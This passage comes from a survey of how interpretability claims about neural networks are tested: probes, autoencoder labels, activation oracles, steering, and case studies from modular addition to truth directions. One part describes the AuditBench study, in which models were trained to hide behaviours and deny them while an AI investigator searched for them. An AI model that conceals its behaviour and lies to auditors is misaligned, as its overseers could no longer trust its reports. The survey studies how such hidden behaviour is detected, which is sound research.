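The passages that activate a feature most may also be unrepresentative. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 passages, of which only 300 are deceptive, including the 20 that activate it most. If the check covers only those 20, the label "deception" will fit every one, even though it is wrong for 700 of the 1,000 passages on which the feature is active.

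A better way to check a feature's label is to have someone use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The passages should include some that activate it moderately and some near misses. For a deception feature, *Case Study* suggests sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical statements as near misses, since they may use similar language without any intention to deceive. Even a label that passes this test only describes when the feature is active, so researchers need to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model uses it.

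According to the page, most features have weak support. The evidence it covers fills in only one comparison in Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods, the one between autoencoders with different random starts. These autoencoders share few features apart from the strongest ones. The page gives no figures for its verdicts, so they are more useful as a list of missing tests than as a measurement of how many features are real.

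### Recurrence across networks

An internal structure that appears in separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one random start. According to Barez and colleagues, what a model represents and when it learns it tend to be similar across random starts. But the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. Researchers should therefore look for the same relationships among internal variables rather than the same neuron.

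Training a second *autoencoder* on the same network is a different test. If a feature recurs, it probably isn't an accident of the autoencoder's training, but it could still be specific to that network, or appear because both autoencoders tend to merge concepts.

Comparing networks whose activations have different lengths requires a map between their activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map could create agreement between the networks by itself. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps to neutral text without any labels for truthfulness or sentiment, so the maps couldn't simply learn these concepts. Probes moved from one model to another achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance detection of the second model's own probes. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the second model's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

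These results suggest that the models are more alike in how researchers can read a concept than in how researchers can change it. However, nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The translation also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

Finding the same representation in several networks doesn't rule out an error common to all of them. Models that learn from similar text may all come to represent something that tends to accompany deception in that text, and researchers may then mislabel it as deception in every model.

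### Reports in words

The simplest way to investigate a language model's internal state is to ask the model about it. A correct answer could depend on that state, but it could also come from the question or from what people have written about similar systems. For example, a model asked how it matches brackets might describe a counter because programming textbooks do, whether or not it has one.

Researchers have also trained language models, called *activation oracles*, to answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that start as copies of the model under investigation. Researchers insert that model's activations, one for each token of its text, at reserved places in the oracle's prompt and train the oracle to answer correctly. The paper distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether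 the oracle can put it into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the activation lacks it.

An oracle's correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) identifies *text inversion* as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle may work out the text and answer from that. Suppose the model has just processed "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and someone asks the oracle whether the model represents this as false. The oracle could recover the sentence and answer "yes" because it learned in training that the capital is Canberra, without detecting anything about truth in the activation.

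Bauer and colleagues also found that current oracles invent details and give vague answers. They report that several changes to the training, such as supplying activations from more layers, made the oracles noticeably easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles also give no sign of how certain they are of their answers.

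A small experiment in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which the paper calls anecdotal, shows why it is worth comparing an oracle with a simpler method. A model wrote 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle marked three details as doubtful, and two of those were wrong. Someone choosing three details at random would do at least this well about 9% of the time. But asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well as the oracle, so the activations offered no clear advantage in this example.

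### Which methods share faults?

A fault in the examples, the direction or the choice of label can affect several methods at once. The table shows the main overlaps.

| Method | Assumption | Typical false positive | Faults shared with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The labelled groups differ only in the property, and the probe doesn't compute it | The probe detects something that accompanies the property, or something the network doesn't use | Biased labels, with steering and with patching between the same examples |
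| Ablation and patching | The replacement changes only the intended variable | The patch also transfers other information, or general damage looks like a specific effect | Badly matched inputs, with probes and steering; abnormal activations, with steering |
| Steering | The push changes one concept and leaves the network in a normal state | A strong push changes several things, or tips an answer that was already uncertain | The same labels as the probe, or the same direction as the autoencoder feature |
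| Reading the weights | The direct effect matters, and later layers don't cancel it | The highest-scoring words look meaningful, but the variable has little effect | A wrong direction, if it came from a probe or autoencoder; familiar names, with labels |
| Sparse autoencoder | Concepts have separate directions and few are active at once | The feature merges concepts that often occur together | A preference for merged concepts, with other autoencoders |
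| Automatic label | The top passages are typical of the feature | The label fits only those passages | The same passages, if they are also the test; familiar names, with oracles |
| Recurrence | The networks have no common cause of error | All of them learned the same misleading association | Similar training text, and any fault in the method used on each network |
| Self-report or oracle | The answer depends on the internal state | The answer comes from the text or from general knowledge | Familiar names, with labels; direct effects on words, with steering |

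Steering along an autoencoder feature can provide useful evidence for its label. *Case Study* gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that makes a model write about bridges when researchers increase it. Examining the passages that most activate the feature can't reveal this effect, so steering is a further check on the label. But the passages and the steering effect both concern the same direction, which may combine several concepts. Researchers also often raise a feature to five or ten times its usual value, and the model may not use it the same way at normal strength.

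Combining steering with self-reports is riskier. If researchers add the bridge direction and then ask a model what it is thinking about, it may well answer "bridges". But the direction makes the model more likely to write about bridges in any context, so it would probably give the same answer even if it had no access to its own internal states. A control question unrelated to internal states, such as what to cook for dinner, would show how often the steered model mentions bridges anyway.

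An automatic label and an oracle's description can agree simply because both come from language models that tend to use familiar concepts. Researchers can reduce this problem by having both methods select from a list of closely related descriptions, such as "deception", "sarcasm" and "formal denial", without access to each other's answers.

Reading the weights and patching have less in common. Suppose someone finds a direction for impatience using Braun's two-answer questions. Before running further tests, they could use the weights to predict which words the direction should make more likely. They could then patch only the part of the activation along that direction between stories about patient and impatient people that contain no answer letters. If the direction stood for the letter B instead, the weights should show it raising the probability of "B" more than that of words such as "now"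 and "immediately", and the patching should barely change how the stories continue.

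## What has converging evidence shown in small networks?

Small networks that learn exact tasks are well suited to combining these methods, because researchers can examine every part of the network and know every right answer. But some of the best-studied networks fit more than one interpretation.

### Counting without number words

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read between 1 and 20 copies of a symbol D, followed by a trigger T, and then output the same number of R's and an end symbol. No symbol stands for a number. Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. Grant and colleagues analysed the networks once they were over 99% accurate.

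Some of the networks were *recurrent*, meaning that they keep a list of numbers, called the state, and update it with each new symbol. The state must therefore contain any information the network will use later. Grant and colleagues compared the networks with three programs that each solve the task.

| Program | What it tracks | After six D's, T and two R's |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | One count that rises with each D and falls with each R | 4 |
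| Up-Up | Separate counts of D's and R's | 6 and 2 |
| Recompute | No running total; it adds 1 for each D and subtracts 1 for each R, afresh at every step | (1+1+1+1+1+1) − (1+1) |

To tell the first two apart, they searched for a rotation of the state (a new set of perpendicular axes) that put one of a program's variables on its own axes. They then replaced the values on those axes with values from another sequence. Suppose the other sequence had three D's and one R so far, and the sequence being changed had two R's. Swapping in the Up-Down count, 3 − 1 = 2, should make the network produce two more R's. Swapping in only the Up-Up count of D's should make it produce 3 − 2 = 1 more, because the count of R's stays at two.

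In networks that used different symbols for D and R, the Up-Down count passed this test more often than either of the Up-Up counts. A plot of one network's state, which did not rely on any program, also supported the Up-Down count. The state moved along a line while the network read D's, jumped sideways at T, and moved back along a parallel line during the R's.

Correlation alone would have been misleading. In a network with a state of 20 numbers, two of the numbers followed the count closely, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time. The count was spread across many numbers. It was also less exact than a variable in a program, since swaps failed more often when the quantities were large or far apart.

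When D and R were the same symbol, however, no rotation matched either program well. In the plot, the state returned to the start of a second line and moved along it in the *same* direction, at a speed that depended on the quantity. Grant and colleagues wrote another program to describe this pattern, but it reached only 58.1%.

Grant and colleagues then allowed any reversible linear map, so the axes no longer had to be perpendicular. Both Up-Down and Up-Up now scored above 95%. They suggest this is because the Up-Down count is the difference between the two Up-Up counts, which a linear map can calculate. The two counts can't be recovered from their difference, because 6 − 2 and 7 − 3 are both 4. A state that held only the difference couldn't pass the Up-Up tests, so these networks seem to keep some trace of both totals. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the networks use the Up-Down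 variables the way the first group did.

So even linear maps, which are much less flexible than Sutter and colleagues' maps, couldn't distinguish between these two programs. But they did not fit every program. With one other program, they reached 72.2% when the symbols differed and 89.4% when the symbols matched.

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can use every earlier symbol directly. The two-layer transformers in the study solved the task by recomputing from those symbols rather than keeping a running total. Part of the evidence is a proof that two layers can't carry a total built one symbol at a time through a long sequence, because each layer can pass it on by only one position. Grant and colleagues also replaced the whole first-layer activation at the latest position with one from another sequence. If that activation had contained a running total, the answer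 should have changed to match the other sequence. In 96.4% of trials, the network's answer stayed the same.

However, these transformers didn't rely purely on adding up symbols. Every symbol before T was a D, so the count always equalled the position in the sequence, as depth does in a string of opening brackets. Swapping the values assigned to individual symbols gave the result predicted by the recomputing program 80.0% of the time. This figure rose to 93.5% when Grant and colleagues trained transformers on sequences with meaningless symbols mixed in, so that the count no longer always matched the position.

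### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping at 113. They trained it on 30% of all pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later got the rest right, a delay known as *grokking*.

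Their interpretation is that the network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network

1. converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb);
2. multiplies and adds these to get cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b));
3. gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. One value would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. With five equally weighted values, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

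Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence:

- **Periodic structure.** The first layer's representation of the numbers contains substantial waves at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and later layers use 5 of these 6.
- **Output weights.** Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduce the weights between the neurons and the answers almost exactly. Along these directions, the neurons' activity matches the predicted sine or cosine of w(a+b), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.
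- **Single neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance.
- **Ablation.** Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores makes the network much worse. Removing all the others cuts its *loss*, a measure of prediction error, by 70%.

If the five frequencies in the later layers were random, the chance that all five would be among the first layer's six would be about 1 in 640,000. But any method that uses the first layer's waves would probably keep their frequencies. The match is therefore strong evidence that the network uses these waves, but much weaker evidence that it multiplies them in step 2.

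The interpretation also helped to explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed when restricted to the five frequencies, and this measure began to improve before performance on new pairs did. The circular method had formed by about 9,400 passes through the data. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

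### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another way a network can add numbers that it places on a circle. They call this method the Pizza and Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

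For example, on a 12-hour clock with 12 at 0°, the following pairs all add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the line through 15° and 195°. The last two columns give the score for the right answer.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 15° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 | 195° | 1 | 0.97 |

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, where every line crosses, so the method can't determine their sum. Networks compensate by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

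Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add numbers, with totals wrapping around to 0 at 59. One had ordinary *attention*, the mechanism that lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each earlier symbol, while the other had constant attention. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but they differed on three tests.

| Test | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
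|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a and nudging b | Usually below 100% | 100% | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with the three main circles only | Errors don't depend on a − b | Errors concentrated at certain values of a − b | 100% | 91.4% |

The first test works because the Clock multiplies a's coordinates by b's, so the effect of changing a depends on b. The Pizza uses only the average of the two sets of coordinates, so changing either set by the same amount has the same effect.

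The network with constant attention shows why a rival interpretation matters. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained over 99%. Someone who knew only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise.

This doesn't overturn Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network. That network had ordinary attention, and the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its scores. But a Pizza network would probably also have shown periodic structure and failed without its main frequencies. Those two lines of evidence support the circle in both cases, and we need other evidence to show how the network uses it.

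Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clearly circular representations, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. How the others do the task remains largely unexplained.

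*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind such differences. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm depends on what we want to know. Both represent numbers as angles and give the highest score to c = a + b, but only the Clock needs to multiply its inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies why training reliably produces waves from random starting weights. It proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network start with an advantage by chance and come to dominate during training.

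*Case Studies*, a web page that grades published claims about how networks work, gives the modular addition claim its highest verdict, "Validated (within scope)". That seems fair if the scope is the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed and others shown to work the same way, but it would be too generous if the scope were every network that adds correctly.

### Two readings of one permutation network

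Different networks used different methods for modular addition. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) disagreed about networks of the same design trained on the same task.

The task is to combine two rearrangements, or *permutations*, of five objects. There are 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always gives one of the 120. The network receives the two permutations as arbitrary labels and must output the label of the result. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a *group*, and numbers under modular addition also form one.

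Chughtai and colleagues argue that the network multiplies matrices. Each permutation a can have a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a) × ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined permutation. The network then gives each answer c a score equal to the *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab) × ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is highest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 × cos(w(a+b−c)), so the method Nanda and colleagues described is a special case of this one.

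The main network they studied used two sets of matrices. In the *sign* representation, each permutation gets a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number. The *standard* representation uses four-by-four matrices. Their evidence followed the same plan as for modular addition:

- The two predicted scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Using only those two scores cut the loss by 70%.
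- The network's representations of its inputs could have occupied 120 dimensions but used 17, exactly the number that the two sets of matrices need.
- Seven neurons dealt only with the sign and 119 only with the standard representation. The other two were always off.
- Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone did no harm.

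Stander and colleagues repeated the setup and looked at the neurons' inputs before the nonlinear step, which turns negative sums into 0. Almost every neuron received only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a *coset*, which here means a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving object 5 to place 2.

Their explanation is that each neuron tests something about the combined permutation. Take a neuron that tests whether the combination moves object 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves object 5 to one of five places. The second takes an object from one of the five places and puts it in place 1. The combination moves object 5 to place 1 only if these are the same place. Suppose the neuron uses these values:

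| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves object 5 to | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second permutation fills place 1 from | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two places match, the values add up to 0. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative, and the neuron is active only if it is positive. An active neuron means that object 5 did *not* end up in place 1. An inactive neuron only raises the chance that the object is there from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3, because the sum could also have been negative. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the first neuron's sum is negative. With tests for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify the permutation.

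A short calculation shows why both readings could have so much support. The trace in the standard representation is one less than the number of objects that c puts in the same place as ab. Suppose the 25 tests work perfectly, and an answer gets a vote for each object it puts in the right place.

| Possible answer c | Trace | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right permutation | 4 | 5 |
| Right except for two objects that have changed places | 2 | 3 |
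| Every object in the wrong place | −1 | 0 |

The two columns always differ by exactly 1, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the network's answer, so the outputs can't distinguish between the two readings. The evidence about input representations can't either, since the standard matrices contain the same information as a list of which object goes to which place. Ablation also fails to distinguish them, because removing ρ(ab) also removes the results of the tests, so the network should fail under either reading.

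The readings differ over what single neurons do. A neuron that received an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries could have a different input for each of the 120 permutations. The coset reading predicts that a neuron's input takes only a few values, and Stander and colleagues found this. This seems to be evidence that the coset reading captures something the matrix reading leaves out, although it doesn't make the matrix reading false as a description of the outputs. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to understand why the two teams had disagreed, and that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

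Chughtai and colleagues also trained the network from 50 random starts, with the same task and design each time. The general method recurred, but the internal variables varied because the networks learned different sets of matrices. Most often they learned two sets, typically the sign and standard ones, but some learned more.

### Testing an interpretation with a proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares interpretations of these networks by trying to turn each one into a proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would give its exact accuracy, so such a proof is interesting only because a good interpretation should make a shorter check possible. For instance, if a neuron has the same input for every permutation in a coset, the proof needs to check only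 one permutation per coset.

The proof must assume the worst case for any behaviour that the interpretation leaves unexplained. The coset interpretation left so much unexplained that the bounds from its proof were *vacuous*, meaning that they guaranteed nothing useful. The paper's own interpretation, based on structures it calls ρ-sets, gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. Its proof replaces the network with an idealised version, so symmetrical that one run is enough to check its accuracy, and then bounds how far the real network can differ from it.

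The coset account could be true but incomplete even though its bound is vacuous, because we can know that each neuron is constant on certain sets without knowing how the neurons fit together. The useful bounds show that the ρ-set account includes enough of the mechanism to guarantee accuracy, though a rival account could too. These bounds can't be a product of a flexible map or badly chosen examples, because a proof covers every input.

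Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether we can tell if two networks work the same way before we know how either works. They create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks share an interpretation, the activations of one should be about as similar to those of the other's variants as to those of its own variants.

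They tested this on networks whose interpretation they had fixed in advance. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Their score for a pair of networks runs from 0, if a network always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network, to 1, if there is no difference. Networks with the same solution scored high. Networks with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. The method can therefore detect broad similarities as well as exact matches, at least in networks built by hand. Trained networks might mix several solutions, as some of Zhong and colleagues' seemed to.

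### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Researchers can also find the right information but mislabel the internal variable that carries it. One example comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move turns over any opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own.

Suppose a network reads a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. It might represent each disc as black or white, or as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The second option would let the network use one rule for both players, since a legal move has to trap the other side's discs, whatever their colour.

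A piece's colour can be written as s = 1 for black and −1 for white, and the turn as t = 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Ownership is then r = s × t, which is 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If the network stores r along one direction for each square, and t somewhere else, a probe with a nonlinear step could multiply the two and recover the colour perfectly, because s = r × t. A researcher who tried only this probe would conclude that the network represents black and white.

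An intervention could seem to confirm the label "black". Suppose black is about to move, and the researcher alters the activation until the probe classifies a white disc as "black". This also changes the disc from "yours" to "mine", so both labels predict the same new set of legal moves. If white is about to move, the same procedure changes "mine" to "yours", and the predictions agree again. The probe accounts for whose turn it is, so the label "black" passes every test.

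A fixed push along a single direction would reveal the difference.

| Player about to move | If the direction stands for "black", the disc becomes | If it stands for "mine", the disc becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Black |
| White | Black | White |

A linear probe would also help distinguish colour from ownership. With equal numbers of black and white turns, the stored value r matches the colour half the time and is its opposite otherwise, so a linear probe that could use only r would do no better than chance on colour but would easily predict ownership. But if all the training positions had black to move, the probe would succeed on both.

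*Case Studies* gives the rating "Causally suggestive" to the claim that a network represents the Othello board, two levels below its rating for modular addition. It objects to the label "world model" because the label implies more than that a linear probe can read the board. One reason for caution is that accuracy on individual squares doesn't establish that the network represents one coherent board. A probe that was right about each square 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 squares right only 53% of the time. A network could also compute each square with a separate shortcut, without any step that keeps the squares consistent.

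### Predicting a shape in advance

In the cases above, researchers mostly found a structure and then explained it, but a theory can sometimes predict the structure before anyone looks at a network. Suppose a source switches among three hidden states and produces symbols according to known rules. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' theorem, and for some sources the points form an intricate pattern that researchers can calculate from the rules alone.

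If a network trained to predict the symbols tracks these beliefs, its activations might contain the same pattern. A researcher could look for it by fitting a linear map from the activations to the triangle. A match would be less surprising than the intricate pattern makes it seem, because the researcher chooses the map after seeing the data.

As with any linear probe, a close match on new sequences would rule out simple overfitting, but not a network that just remembers recent symbols. With three kinds of symbol, the last four can occur in 81 combinations. If a network had a separate activation for each combination, a linear map could reproduce any pattern that depends only on those four symbols. A sensible control is to fit the same activations to beliefs calculated from the wrong rules. If that works just as well, the original match is little evidence that the network encodes beliefs based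 on the right rules.

The coin counter shows that the wrong rules can sometimes fit perfectly. After ten tosses with m heads, an interpretation with a flat prior gives a probability of (m+1)/12 that the next toss is heads, and one with a strong prior gives (m+10)/30. Both are linear in m, so if one linear map can recover the first probability from the activations, another can recover the second. The researcher would have to fit a single map to sequences of different lengths to tell the interpretations apart.

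Another possible explanation is that the network represents only the probabilities of the next symbol, which it needs for its task. For many sources with three states and three symbols, a linear map can convert those probabilities into the beliefs, so the triangle pattern would appear even if the network represented nothing else.

A better test uses a source with two hidden states that differ only in their later effects. Suppose the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both state A and state B, but the symbol after that is always 0 if the source was in A and always 1 if it was in B. An observer who is 90% sure of A and one who is 90% sure of B make the same forecast for the next symbol and opposite forecasts for the one after. If the activations separate these two beliefs, the network represents more than its next prediction. If they don't, a transformer may still forecast both symbols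 correctly, because it can go back to the earlier symbols when they become relevant, as Grant and colleagues' transformers did when they counted.

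## What has converging evidence shown in large language models?

Large language models are harder to interpret than the networks that count symbols or add numbers. Researchers can't try every input, and they often study states that are hard to define, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. They can still test one interpretation with several methods and look for other explanations of the results.

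### Is the argument valid, or is the conclusion true?

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of them are true. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats (as long as canines exist). In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested whether models distinguish validity from *plausibility*, which they define as the actual truth of the conclusion. They built 1,280 arguments, half with true conclusions and half with false, and asked ten models which arguments were valid.

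The table shows how often one model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave the right answer.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

When it answered at once, the model did much worse if the truth of the conclusion pointed to the wrong answer.

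For each layer, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a validity direction, the mean difference between activations just before the answers "valid" and "invalid". They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way from statements that the model labeled true or false. In late layers, pushing activations along either direction reversed almost all of the model's answers on the matching task. The validity results alone might have led someone to conclude that the validity direction encodes only validity.

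But in the two main models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and each could also reverse answers on the other task. Two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether one term is broader than another, had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. The overlap therefore doesn't arise just because both tasks have two possible answers. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the validity direction has poor discriminant validity.

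Steering across tasks adds less to this evidence than it seems to. Suppose a model's answer depends on which side of the midpoint between the "valid" and "invalid" averages its activation falls along the validity direction. An activation at the "valid" average must then move more than halfway to the "invalid" average to change the answer. If the plausibility difference vector is as long as the validity difference vector and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, subtracting the plausibility vector moves the activation 60% of the way, past the midpoint. The overlap between the two vectors could therefore be enough to explain why steering with plausibility changes the model's validity answers.

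Part of the overlap may come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's answers to study the model's own judgements. From the accuracies above, about 69% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B immediately called valid had true conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. Even if the model stored validity and truth along perpendicular directions, the calculated validity direction would contain some of the truth direction. More biased answers would produce more overlap, which might also help explain why models with more similar directions tended to be more biased. But biased labels can't easily explain all the overlap, because written reasoning removed most of the bias without significantly changing the similarity.

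The models may still have separate information about validity. When the conclusion was false, Qwen2.5-32B called 61% of the valid arguments valid, but only 2% of the invalid ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced its average accuracy gap between helpful and misleading conclusions from 35 percentage points to 7 by adding the average difference between activations on the two tasks at the layer where this worked best. Alternatively, the shared part of the two directions might represent accepting a claim, since "valid" and "true" both express acceptance. The control tasks don't test this, because neither asks the model to accept or reject a claim.

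### Directions for truth

The plausibility direction is a *truth direction*, which separates statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark as showing that steering along such a direction can make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Reading and intervention therefore give consistent evidence, but a direction could pass both tests if it represented what people commonly believe or what is likely to appear in text.

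The examples in this table show how to separate the three interpretations.

| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are animals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogs are cats | No | No | No |
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Moon is made of green cheese | No | No | Yes |
| A wardrobe is heavier than a sandwich | Yes | Yes | No |

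Bertolazzi and colleagues' study used statements about categories, such as "some dogs are canines" and "some dogs are cats". Truth and common belief agree on all such simple cases, so the study couldn't separate them. It also didn't test likelihood against truth.

The goldfish statement is useful only if the model can identify it as false. Otherwise, a direction that tracks what the model treats as true would give the same reading as one that tracks common belief. So researchers would need misconceptions that the model reliably identifies as false.

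A direction that passed these tests might still not encode a belief. Chalmers distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it, such as belief, desire or supposition. If a prompt includes "suppose that Paris is in Germany", a direction might mark "Paris is in Germany" as true for the purposes of the prompt. The model could use that mark in its reasoning and still answer correctly when asked where Paris really is.

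The gap that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found between detecting truthfulness and steering it is a further reason for caution, and *AuditBench* (2026) gives another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained models to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them, then had an AI investigator look for the behaviours. They steered the models along a direction for honesty, which they calculated from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. If this made the models describe themselves truthfully, it should have helped the investigator. But the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. In these models, the direction seems to have represented whether a response sounds like a confession more than whether it is true.

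### Ratings of internal states

Some researchers ask models to rate their own states, for instance to assess the models' welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They tested these four states in eight models, giving 32 pairs of model and state. The models had 1 to 27 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts.

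Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each response, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, and left the question out of the rest of the conversation. For the rating, they used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They built each probe by comparing activations from responses where they had told the model to act in opposite ways, such as happy and sad.

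Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores fell, although a rating and a probe that measured the same state should have changed together. Once Martorell and Bianchi had allowed for these trends, the relationship between ratings and probe scores depended on where they read the probe. The table shows how many standard deviations a rating rose on average when the probe score rose by one, with a range for the four states.

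| Where the probe read the activation | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Across the response, before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the same point after an ordinary user message | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The last row shows that the question itself, and not just the position of the reading, strengthened the relationship. The question typically moved the probe score by about 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. So asking for a rating changed the quantity that the rating was supposed to report. Martorell and Bianchi also note that the probe may partly detect the rating the model is about to give, in which case the agreement after the question could come from measuring the same answer twice.

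They also steered the models along each probe's direction while asking for a rating. The rating changed significantly in the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs. But they compared the effect with random directions in only two models, using 20 random directions of the same length. In 4 of the 8 pairs tested, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 random ones. A direction with no special role would have the largest effect about 1 time in 21, so if the pairs were independent, the chance of at least four such results would be about 0.03%. Some of the effects therefore probably depend on the probe's direction, but the others may come from a large push in any direction.

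A good rating of wellbeing should also be more closely related to the wellbeing probe than to the other probes. The matching probe had the strongest relationship with the rating in only 9 of the 32 pairs, when chance would give 8. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations with the interest probe and by only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings were more closely related to their matching probes than chance would predict, but the effect was weak.

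The probes might be at fault, but they passed two checks that didn't use ratings. When the model was steered along the probes, another language model judged its responses to be, for example, happier. When Martorell and Bianchi told the model to express a state, the probe scores changed as expected in 31 of 32 pairs. These checks support the claim that the probes detect the mood a response expresses, which the model itself may not have. Still, a rating that doesn't follow even the mood of the model's last response is a poor measure of a deeper state.

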